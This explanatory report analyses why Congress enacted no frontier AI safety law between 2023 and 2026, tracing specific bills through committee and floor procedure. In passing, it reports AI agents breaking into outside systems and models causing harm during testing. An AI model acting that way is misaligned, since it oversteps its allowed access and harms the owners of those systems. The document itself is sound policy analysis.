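# Why the US Congress enacted no frontier AI safety law, 2023 to 2026

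## What would count as a frontier AI safety law, and how a bill becomes one

From January 2023 to early December 2026, members of Congress wrote many bills that would require developers of the most capable AI models to test, report on or limit them. None became law. Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill not passed by the end of it lapses. In the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, while Democrats controlled the Senate and, under Joe Biden, the White House. In the 119th, which runs to January 2027, Republicans control all three, with Donald Trump as president. As of early December 2026 it is still sitting, in the "lame duck" weeks between the November election and the arrival of new members.

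People blame Congress's failure to pass a frontier AI safety law on the White House, the AI industry's money, division between the parties, rivalry between committees, a dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws, fear of losing ground to China, and voters who worry about AI but seldom base their vote on it. Weighing these explanations requires a definition of such a law and some knowledge of where a bill can stall.

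### What the definition takes in

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make them. Here, a frontier AI safety law means a federal statute that places binding duties on the developers of those models to prevent severe harm, such as a mass-casualty attack or the loss of human control over an AI system. The law could require testing, reporting, audits, licensing or compliance with technical standards.

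The definition excludes state laws, presidential orders and companies' voluntary promises because they are not federal statutes. It excludes research funding because that imposes no duty on anyone. A law that made permanent the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, would also impose no duty if companies could still decline its tests. The definition also excludes some measures because of whom they bind. Limits on exporting advanced chips bind chip sellers, and rules on government use of AI bind federal agencies. Deepfake laws mostly bind the people who post images and the platforms that host them, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, on intimate images published without consent, does not count.

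A bill would not meet the definition just by overriding state laws, but one that also required developers to test their models would, however weak the tests. Even a statute requiring developers to send the government a yearly report on catastrophic risks would qualify.

### From introduction to signature

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill without anyone's approval, but the later stages are less open. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the stages and who controls each one.

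The first step is referral to committee. In the House, the Speaker, on the parliamentarian's advice, sends a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it and designates one as primary. The Senate almost always sends a bill only to the committee with jurisdiction over its main subject. Referrals are public and do not kill a bill by themselves, but a House bill that covers several subjects may need the support of several committee chairs from the start.

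The committee chair decides which bills get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. A chair can stop a bill by leaving it off the agenda, without holding a vote or giving a reason, and the public record then ends at the referral. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority for the bill, so recorded defeats are scarce. After a successful vote, the committee must still file the bill with the chamber, which can take a while.

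A bill that clears committee goes onto a calendar, and many never leave it. In the House, the majority party's leaders choose which bills reach the floor. They can use "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. They can also ask the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, to set terms that let the bill pass by a simple majority. If they decline to schedule a bill, the only record is its place on the calendar. Members can bypass their leaders with a discharge petition, which forces a bill to the floor if a majority of the House signs it. According to the ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs*, a bloc of Republicans used such tools in 2025 to get around the Speaker and advance bipartisan measures.

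The Senate has no comparable way for a majority to speed up a bill. Debate on most questions has no time limit, so senators can filibuster, which means preventing a final vote by prolonging debate or threatening to. Ending debate requires cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths agree (usually 60 of 100), up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before a simple majority can pass the bill. The Senate may have to go through this once to take up the bill and again to finish it. A failed cloture vote is very good evidence because it records which senators voted for and against ending debate. But a majority leader has little reason to use days of floor time on a vote he expects to lose, so a bill can stall without leaving that record.

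Both chambers must then pass the same text. Usually the second chamber accepts the first one's version. Otherwise they trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to negotiate. Formal conferences have become rare. The Congressional Record lists one conference report for each chamber in 2023 and none in 2024. Leaders and committee chairs in either chamber can let the talks lapse, and often there is no public explanation of why the two published texts were never reconciled.

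The president acts last and has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Biden vetoed 13 measures in the 118th Congress, and Congress overrode none. The Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) shows that all nine of the 2023 vetoes were of resolutions disapproving a federal regulation or a District of Columbia law. Presidents seldom need a veto to stop a bill. The Congressional Research Service points out that because overrides are rare, Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process. An AI bill could therefore fail because of White House opposition without ever reaching the president's desk.

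### Two shortcuts

The Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent, which skips the formal steps. A senator asks the chamber to take up or pass a bill, and if nobody objects, it does so without a recorded vote. A single objection blocks the request. The record names a senator who objects on the floor, but senators often stop a request before it gets there by placing a "hold," a notice to their party leader, traditionally by letter, that they intend to object. Leaders usually honor holds because the senator could retaliate with a filibuster.

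Since 2011 the Senate has expected senators to publish their holds within two session days. For example, the Senate Calendar of Business' *Notice of Intent to Object to Proceeding* lists Senator Ron Wyden's notice of July 20, 2023 against a bill that would have made online services report certain drug offenses. How many other senators comply is unknown. The Congressional Research Service's *"Holds" in the Senate*, from 2017, found 24 published notices in the Congress of 2011–12, nine in the next and 34 in the one after, but warned against treating those figures as a count of holds. Senators can also object by telephone or in conversation, and it is unclear whether the disclosure rule covers either. One unnamed senator can therefore keep a bill from passing by unanimous consent, although a leader with 60 votes who is willing to use the floor time could still bring it up.

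The other shortcut is to place a bill's text inside must-pass legislation, which Congress expects to enact every year. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, though annual spending bills are also used. NAIOP's *House and Senate Return for the Last Week of the 2025 Session* (2025) recorded that the House passed the NDAA for the 2026 fiscal year by 312 to 112. Senate amendments generally don't have to concern the bill's subject, and the House can waive its own stricter rule. A proposal added this way does not need its own floor time or its own 60 votes, but it depends on the party leaders and committee chairs who settle the final text, largely in private. The public can see that a provision was in one chamber's version and missing from the law, but it is harder to establish who removed it.

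### How often bills become law

Members of the 118th Congress introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions, the two kinds of measure that can become law. This total combines the 2023 and 2024 figures in the Congressional Record's *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists show 34 public laws from the first session and 240 from the second, so 274 measures, or 1.7 percent, became law.

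The 119th Congress has enacted a smaller share so far. Members had introduced at least 15,071 such measures by the end of August 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2025) and *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026), which together omit December 2025. Congress had enacted 149 laws by November 23, 2026, or just under 1 percent of that number. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 from the first session, and its *Public Laws* lists 77 from the second. The share may well rise, because Congress enacts many of its laws near the end of its term. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows* (2024) counted only 106 laws on October 23, 2024, so more than 60 percent of the 118th Congress's laws came after that date.

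Most bills fail in the chamber where they were introduced. Of the 16,202 bills in the 118th Congress, excluding joint resolutions, committees in that chamber reported about 8.5 percent. The chamber itself passed 935, or 5.8 percent, and the other chamber then passed 273 of those, or about 29 percent. The Senate advanced fewer of its own bills than the House did. House committees reported 831 House bills and the House passed 660, while Senate committees reported 547 Senate bills and the Senate passed 275.

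Most bills fail, partly because they are so easy to introduce. A member can file one to state a position, to please a constituency or to have text ready for someone else's legislative package. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, which also counts resolutions that cannot become law, shows that introductions rose by three-quarters, from 10,964 in the Congress of 2009–10 to 19,315 in the 118th. Completed measures fell only from 311 to 275, so the success rate dropped mainly because members introduced more measures.

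These rates are only a rough guide to an AI bill's chances. They understate the chances because the same proposal often exists as a House bill and a Senate bill, only one of which can become law, and because a bill whose text passes inside a larger one counts as a failure. The Indiana Lawyer's *Congress limps toward the end of a disappointing session* attributes part, but not all, of the 118th Congress's low count to such bundling. The rates also overstate the chances, because most laws are small. Of the 77 in the 2026 list, 69 run to five pages or fewer, and many of those convey a parcel of land, rename something or extend an existing program. Four spending laws fill 797 of that session's 1,126 pages. A bill that imposes new duties on some of the world's richest companies has little in common with the typical bill that passes. No title in the list mentions AI, although the title of a 567-page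 spending law reveals little about its contents.

We can infer little from the absence of a law. If members had introduced 40 frontier AI safety bills, each with the average 1.7 percent chance of becoming law and each independent of the rest, the probability that none would pass would be 0.983^40, or about one half. Real bills share committees, leaders and a president, so they tend to fail together, which makes it more likely that none would pass.

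### Why one missing law can have several causes

A bill needs agreement at every stage, so several obstacles can each be enough to stop it. For example, a committee chair might refuse to schedule a bill that 41 senators would filibuster and the president would veto. If the chair relented, the bill would still fail at a later stage. The same bill would also have failed without the filibuster, or without the veto, so it seems that none of the three obstacles caused the failure.

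A bill that never leaves committee doesn't show whether later obstacles, such as the filibuster, would have stopped it. Those obstacles may still have mattered, because a chair who privately likes a bill may shelve it if the Senate or the president would reject it anyway. Failure in committee is therefore compatible with almost any explanation, and more than nine in ten bills fail there anyway. Better evidence comes from who blocked the bills and, above all, from what happened when a suspected cause weakened, such as when a new president took office, a chair stepped down, or a company changed sides. If bills then moved, the cause mattered, but if they advanced one stage and stalled again, there was another obstacle too.

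The table lists what we would expect to see if each cause had been decisive. The last row covers the alternative, that AI bills simply failed as most bills do.

| Proposed cause | Where bills should die | Who should be seen blocking them | What should change when the cause weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party division | On party-line committee votes, or short of 60 votes in the Senate | The minority party in the Senate; majority leaders who shelve the other party's bills | Bills with sponsors from both parties should get clearly further |
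| Dispute over state AI laws | In talks over a package, after members broadly agree on developers' duties | Members who reject duties without preemption (a federal override of state laws), and members who reject preemption | A deal on preemption, or a bill that avoids it, should bring quick movement |
| Committee rivalry | Between referral and the floor, or after one committee has approved a bill | Chairs and senior minority members of competing committees | Bills under a single committee, or under new chairs, should advance |
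| The White House | Before a floor vote, or by veto | The president, White House advisers, and party leaders following their wishes | Bills should move after a change of president or of the president's position |
| Industry money | Early and quietly, or through the weakening of their text | Members whom companies lobby or fund, with the companies opposing the bills | Bills should advance when major companies support them or split |
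| Competition with China | Wherever members judge that a bill would slow American developers | National security advocates and officials who cite China | Resistance should ease if China accepts similar limits; chip controls should pass even while it does not |
| Weak voter attention | At scheduling, for want of a place on the agenda | Nobody in particular; leaders give the time to other bills | Markups and floor votes should follow incidents or a rise in public concern |
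| Ordinary attrition and lack of time | In committee, mostly without a hearing | Nobody | Text should pass once it finds room in a must-pass bill or a lame-duck package |

Several rows are similar except in the last column. Industry money and weak voter attention both predict that bills will die in committee with little notice, but they predict different outcomes after a serious AI incident. If voter inattention was the obstacle, public alarm should get bills moving even over the companies' objections. If industry money was the obstacle, alarm should lead to hearings and statements, but the bills should not advance until some of the companies relent.

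## Where each proposal stopped

By the end of September 2026, neither chamber had held a recorded floor vote on a bill placing safety duties on frontier AI developers. Of at least 14 proposals, only three certainly cleared a committee markup, all between July and September 2024. Two of those imposed no duties on developers, and the third targeted companies using AI in sensitive settings, regardless of the model.

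### A licensing outline and two committee votes, 2023–2024

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology, published the first proposal, a one-page outline titled *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It called for a new independent oversight body to license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. To hold a license, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The body could also audit license holders.

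The two senators did not turn the outline into a bill in that Congress, so no committee had anything to mark up. An outline also leaves the hardest choices open, such as how capable a model must be before its developer needs a license and what the regulator does if a model fails a test.

Two other proposals got further. On July 31, 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved ten AI bills with bipartisan support, according to the law firm Mintz's report *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024). One was the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced in November 2023. As introduced, it required companies to send the Commerce Department transparency reports on "high-impact" systems, those used in decisions about things like housing, jobs and credit. It also required them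 to assess the risks of "critical-impact" systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure, and to certify compliance with standards set by the department.

Those duties were binding, but they depended on how a company used AI and very little on how capable the model was. A developer could train the world's most powerful model and have very few obligations to the government under this bill if nobody used the model for one of the listed purposes. The bill therefore only partly fits the definition of a frontier AI safety law.

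The other was the Future of AI Innovation Act, from the committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. According to Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024), the bill was meant to establish the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute would test models and write standards, but companies could decline to take part. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the committee had pulled the bill from a markup in May.

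The House had a close equivalent, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. The House Science Committee approved it along with eight other AI bills on September 11, 2024, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024). Axios had expected the Senate bills to be ready for floor action that month. Mintz thought their chances were very slim in an election year, although Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had talked of passing AI bills in September or December. None of these three bills got a floor vote, and all lapsed in January 2025.

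Committee approval did not carry over into the next Congress. Axios' list of the bills approved in July 2024 includes the CREATE AI Act (computing resources for researchers), the TEST AI Act (testbeds for evaluating AI) and the VET AI Act (voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems). Two years later, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of pending bills, gives the status of all three as "introduced". The only enacted AI law on the tracker is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which was also among the bills approved in July 2024. Thune, a sponsor of one of the two approved Senate bills, gained control of the floor schedule when he became Senate majority leader in January 2025. No vote on a frontier AI bill had followed by the autumn of 2026.

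### A late bill from the Romney group

The first bill written specifically around frontier models and catastrophic harm was the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, introduced in December 2024. Its sponsors were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrats Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, and independent Angus King of Maine. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Before a developer released a very large model, the office would have checked whether the developer had guarded against the model's use in biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks.

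The bill was introduced only a few weeks before the 118th Congress ended, and it never had a markup. Romney retired in January. Nobody had time to oppose the bill, so its failure is almost no evidence of how much opposition it would have met.

### Compulsory testing, 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a full bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), in September 2025. It would set up a program in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already design and test nuclear weapons. The program would examine advanced AI systems and gather data on how likely they are to cause serious incidents. Steptoe gives loss of control and weaponization by adversaries as examples.

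Developers would have to take part. The text bars a developer that does not comply from deploying its system and sets fines of at least $1 million a day. It is narrower than the 2023 outline because it has no general license or new independent agency. It is also much more definite, so a company could work out from it what it would have to do.

A year later the bill had still not received a vote. In September 2026 its sponsors wrote to congressional leaders asking for one (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They cited recent incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

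### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed House proposal began as a "discussion draft" of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Members circulate such drafts to collect comments before introducing a bill. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* includes a supporter's statement that the draft would help gather feedback "as we work toward a practical legislative framework."

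eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, drawing on the official summary, lists many provisions in the draft House bill, including a statutory basis for CAISI, protection for AI whistleblowers, higher penalties for AI fraud, and money for research and AI literacy. The bill required frontier developers to prepare risk plans before releasing the models it covered. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes this as a requirement that large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In exchange, the bill barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws targeting the development of AI models.

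The sponsors also added existing bills to the draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) names several, including Young's new version of the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952), and notes that the draft would extend expiring laws on sharing cyber threat information. Bundling can win a bill more supporters, since each absorbed proposal has its own backers, but it also gives people more to object to. A House Democratic commission on AI refused the same day to support the draft, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

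Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of the larger draft as a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

According to Steptoe's summary, the duties would increase with the size of the developer. Every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when it deployed a new or substantially changed frontier model. Large developers would also have to register with the government, publish and follow a framework for managing risk, report any catastrophic risks from their models, and pay for an independent audit every year.

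The very largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator licensed by the government, to continuously assess how well they were controlling catastrophic risk. The evaluator would report at least every six months. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, deployment, or internal use by the company. A preliminary finding would allow a 45-day order, and a written finding would allow a final order of 90 days. Breaking the ordinary rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. Breaking the emergency provisions could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed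 rules and could change the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency requirements on AI developers about catastrophic risk. As described, this is narrower than the June draft's ban on laws targeting model development.

### Smaller bills in the summer of 2026

Members introduced several narrower frontier bills around the same time. The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have the Commerce Department decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public health. Developers of those models would have to report certain activity within seven days of learning of it or coming to believe it had happened. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) on July 21. It would establish a framework for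 testing frontier models before deployment, but its incident reporting would be voluntary.

Another bill, H.R. 9965, deals only with nuclear danger. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, want the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, to run a nuclear evaluation program for advanced AI. None of the three bills appears on Lau and colleagues' list of bills that advanced in July.

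Other bills come close to meeting the definition. Obernolte and Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sponsored a bill to bar employers from retaliating against employees who report AI security weaknesses or violations. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, proposed rules on what the public can learn about the data and algorithms behind foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed a separate safety law providing, among other things, for federal approval of AI products before release. In August 2026, Steptoe listed the status of all three bills as introduced.

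### The kill switch bills

Two proposals would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) with Moran on July 23, 2026. The bill would require companies to keep the technical means to cut off particular users, suspend access or shut a system down completely, under rules written by the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident.

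The bill would give the government some control over the switch. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a covered incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to act in proportion to the danger, and would audit its compliance. The company could request reconsideration of the order. Companies that broke the law would face civil fines. No committee had marked up the bill by early August, and Lieu was still promoting it publicly in September.

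Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a lighter measure, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a shutdown mechanism controlled by companies, not the government. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy thought it was the only AI measure with a chance of passing in the near term. He said passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November election, and probably during the lame-duck session too.

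On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*). Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill*, an approving article on a conservative site, wrote that Paul objected because the bill carried risks and AI regulation needed to be better understood first.

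This is the clearest case of a named person stopping a frontier AI bill, but it is weak evidence about the Senate as a whole, because Kennedy skipped the committee stage and the other 98 senators did not have to take a position. The objection does show that even a light proposal from a Republican, in a Republican Senate, could not pass without floor time.

Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. One was Kennedy's, and the other was probably either the Hawley-Blumenthal bill or Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because those were the main rivals for the Senate's attention. On September 15, Stanciuc (2026) found in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* that none of the three senators could say when a vote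 might happen.

### The 11 bills that cleared House committees

On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor.

Two likely members of that group are easier to identify than the rest. The House Ways and Means Committee approved the AI Tax Integrity Act, a pilot program for finding inaccurate tax returns, 40 to 0 on July 1. The House Science Committee approved the USA Act, which encourages American participation in setting technical standards, by voice vote on July 21. Neither bill would require a frontier developer to do anything.

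It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act was among the 11. Saxena's article highlights a measure with the same duties (transparency, incident reporting and outside audits), which suggests that it may have been. The timing suggests that it was not. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, shortly before the August recess, and Lau and colleagues do not include it among the bills that advanced in July. On August 3, Steptoe's tracker listed it as introduced, but the tracker gives the same status to the USA Act, which had already cleared committee. A markup in the first half of September remains possible.

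In either case, the bill had no floor vote before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would take no action on AI before a six-week recess running past Election Day, according to Solender. That week, the House did pass a bill on who pays for the electricity that data centers use. St. George (2026) had drawn this contrast the day before the bill passed, in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*.

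By August 2026 the House had passed other AI bills, including ones to help small businesses use AI, assess terrorist use of generative AI and study AI in consumer product safety. In June it passed a children's online safety package that included disclosure rules for chatbots. Those rules bind AI companies, but they are meant to protect minors from particular products and do not require testing for catastrophic risk.

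### The last proposals of the 119th Congress

Three more proposals came in November and December 2026, with the Congress about to end. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy drafted a SAFE AI Act. Warner had introduced a separate bill of the same name in July to restrict the federal government's use of certain models. In the Senate, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act.

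These bills have very little time, as the Romney group's bill did two years earlier, so what happens to them in December will be poor evidence of their support.

### How the duties changed

Later proposals were not always stricter than earlier ones. The 2023 outline was in one respect the strictest of the regulatory plans, because it would have barred developers from operating without a license. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model unless the government intervenes. Sanders's proposed ban is stricter than either, while Kennedy's bill would require much less.

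Among the proposals with detailed text, later ones tended to include stronger duties. The Thune-Klobuchar bill let companies certify themselves. The Romney group wanted a government office to review the largest models before release, and Hawley and Blumenthal added mandatory testing enforced by daily fines. The FRONTIER Act would bring in licensed outside evaluators and let the government halt a model that a company was still developing or using only internally. That power matters because a model can cause harm before release, as the 2026 incidents during testing showed.

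Sponsors also never agreed on a regulator. They chose the Commerce Department most often, but some chose the Energy Department, Homeland Security or a new independent body, and each choice brings in different congressional committees.

Of the 14 proposals made by the end of September 2026, 13 were bills or drafts and one was only an outline. Three had passed a markup, or four if the FRONTIER Act was among Saxena's 11. None of the 14 had received a recorded floor vote. The table shows the furthest stage each is known to have reached and lists the three late proposals separately.

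| Furthest known stage | Proposals | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outline only | Blumenthal-Hawley licensing framework (2023) | 1 |
| Discussion draft | Great American AI Act (June 2026) | 1 |
| Bill, with no confirmed markup | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024); AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025); AI Incident Reporting Act, Secure AI Development Act, FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act, Maloy-Jacobs nuclear evaluation bill and Sanders's superintelligence ban (all 2026) | 8 |
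| Blocked request for unanimous consent | Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (September 2026) | 1 |
| Approved by a committee | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act; Future of AI Innovation Act (both July 2024); AI Advancement and Reliability Act (September 2024) | 3 |
| Recorded floor vote | None | 0 |
| Late proposals, November and December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act; SAFE AI Act draft; MONITOR Act | 3 |

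## Party division, the 60-vote threshold and lack of time

Gridlock is the usual explanation when Congress passes no law on a subject. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so they need support from both parties. They also need time on the Senate floor, which the majority leader allocates. By this account, frontier AI bills failed because the parties wanted different things or because leaders gave priority to other business.

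### Pivotal senators

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained the logic of the 60-vote rule in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). If all 100 senators lined up by how strictly they want to regulate AI developers, strictest first, a bill to make the law stricter would need the support of the first 60. If the 60th senator preferred current law, the bill would fail even if the 59 ahead wanted it. Krehbiel calls such a senator a pivot. When the president opposes the bill, the pivot is the 67th senator, because Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Parties have no formal role in the model, but they make gridlock worse by pulling senators toward the two ends of the line, so that the 60th senator wants something very different from the 50th.

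The model fits frontier AI slightly awkwardly. Federal law puts no safety duties on frontier developers, so current policy is already at the lax end of the line. For a bill to pass, the 60th senator only has to prefer some small duty, such as a yearly report, to none. For the 60-vote rule alone to explain the outcome, at least 41 senators must have preferred no federal duty to the mildest one on offer.

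Alternatively, senators may disagree on several separate questions. A senator may want mandatory tests but refuse to let the Commerce Department run them, or may accept tests only if Congress also overrides state laws. Sixty senators could then agree that Congress should act even though no single bill has 60 votes.

In *Stalemate* (2003), another political scientist, Sarah Binder, used New York Times editorials to list the issues on the national agenda in each Congress since the late 1940s, then calculated the share that each Congress failed to legislate on. Failure was more common when different parties held Congress and the White House, when Congress had few moderates, and when the House and Senate were far apart on policy. So we would expect Republican control of both chambers and the presidency in 2025 and 2026 to have helped a little, but not nearly enough.

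In the 118th Congress, Democrats and allied independents held 51 Senate seats and needed nine Republicans to reach 60 votes. In the 119th, Republicans started with 53 seats and needed seven Democrats. A bill backed by all 47 senators on the Democratic side needed 13 Republicans.

### Schumer's forums and the talks of 2024

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was majority leader until January 2025, tried to build a majority of this kind before there was a bill. In June 2023 he announced a plan for AI legislation, which he pursued with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. From September to December they held nine "AI Insight Forums," where executives, researchers and advocates briefed senators in private. The four senators published a roadmap in May 2024.

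The roadmap contained no bill text. It called on Congress to work up to at least $32 billion a year in non-defense AI spending and left regulation to the committees. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the roadmap said little about guardrails and mentioned data centers once.

This approach was slow. Eleven months passed between Schumer's announcement and the roadmap, nearly half of that Congress's two-year term. The Commerce Committee approved its AI bills at the end of July, just before the August recess and the election campaign, which left only the lame-duck session to pass them.

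At the end of 2024 Schumer announced that talks on a bipartisan AI package had failed, and he blamed Senate Republicans for walking away. Republicans had objected to the substance of Democratic AI policy for months. In their 2024 platform they promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation. Ted Cruz of Texas, then the Commerce Committee's senior Republican, had argued for light regulation like that of the early internet. Republicans also had a tactical reason to wait, because they had just won the Senate and the White House and would be able to write an AI bill on their own terms in January.

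A weakness in Schumer's version is that he controlled the floor throughout 2024 and could have called a vote on the AI bills, making Republicans block them in public. Two of the bills that cleared committee in July had Republican cosponsors. He didn't call a vote, and he spent much of the lame-duck session confirming Biden's judges. That was a reasonable choice for a leader about to lose his majority, since judges need only 51 votes and serve for life. But it means the AI bills lost out to other business as well as to Republican resistance.

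Hickok and Rotenberg, of the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, also blame the secrecy. They had objected to it in a June 2023 letter to Schumer, written with the youth group Encode Justice, which asked him to publish the briefing materials and open later meetings to the public. They point out that the commission on the September 11 attacks, to which Rotenberg testified, took evidence in public on matters of national security. The Senate never released a full record of the forums. They think the secrecy left the press and public with little understanding of the proposals or of why Congress needed to act.

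The secrecy may have lost Schumer some support, and Josh Hawley was among the senators who complained about it. But it probably didn't decide the outcome, because Hawley and Richard Blumenthal worked in the open during the same months and their licensing outline got no further than Schumer's roadmap. Their subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at a televised hearing in May 2023, and they published the outline that September.

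### The Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks of 2026

The senators negotiating the next serious Senate bill were much better placed to advance it. John Thune, now majority leader, controlled the floor schedule, and Cruz controlled the markup as chair of the Commerce Committee. Amy Klobuchar negotiated for the Democrats. Aides told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026) that the new bill built on the one Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in 2024.

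The draft went well beyond that bill, which had let companies certify their own compliance. It would create a "duty of care," a legal obligation on developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the senators were considering letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarized an earlier Reuters story, added that the government could stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still arguing about how far this power should go. The draft would also override state AI laws.

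Klobuchar and Cruz disagreed mainly over who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test them, while Cruz was wary of giving the Commerce Department so much authority. The choice of tester largely determines how strong the law would be. A duty to take reasonable care means little until somebody decides whether a company has met it, and whoever produces the test results the government has to rely on holds, in practice, the power to block a release.

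Cruz had scheduled a markup before the August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce the bill the following week. By the next morning, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go, although Gold still considered the bill the most likely route to a law that year. Maria Cantwell, now the Commerce Committee's ranking member, had raised concerns on X. She was not part of the negotiations and opposed both a light-touch approach and any override of state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard.

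On September 15 Thune called the bill the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get "any traction" with everything else going on. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, said he saw nothing ready for a vote, citing the short calendar and other priorities. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day.

Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," he said, so any committee markup would have to wait until the lame-duck session after the election.

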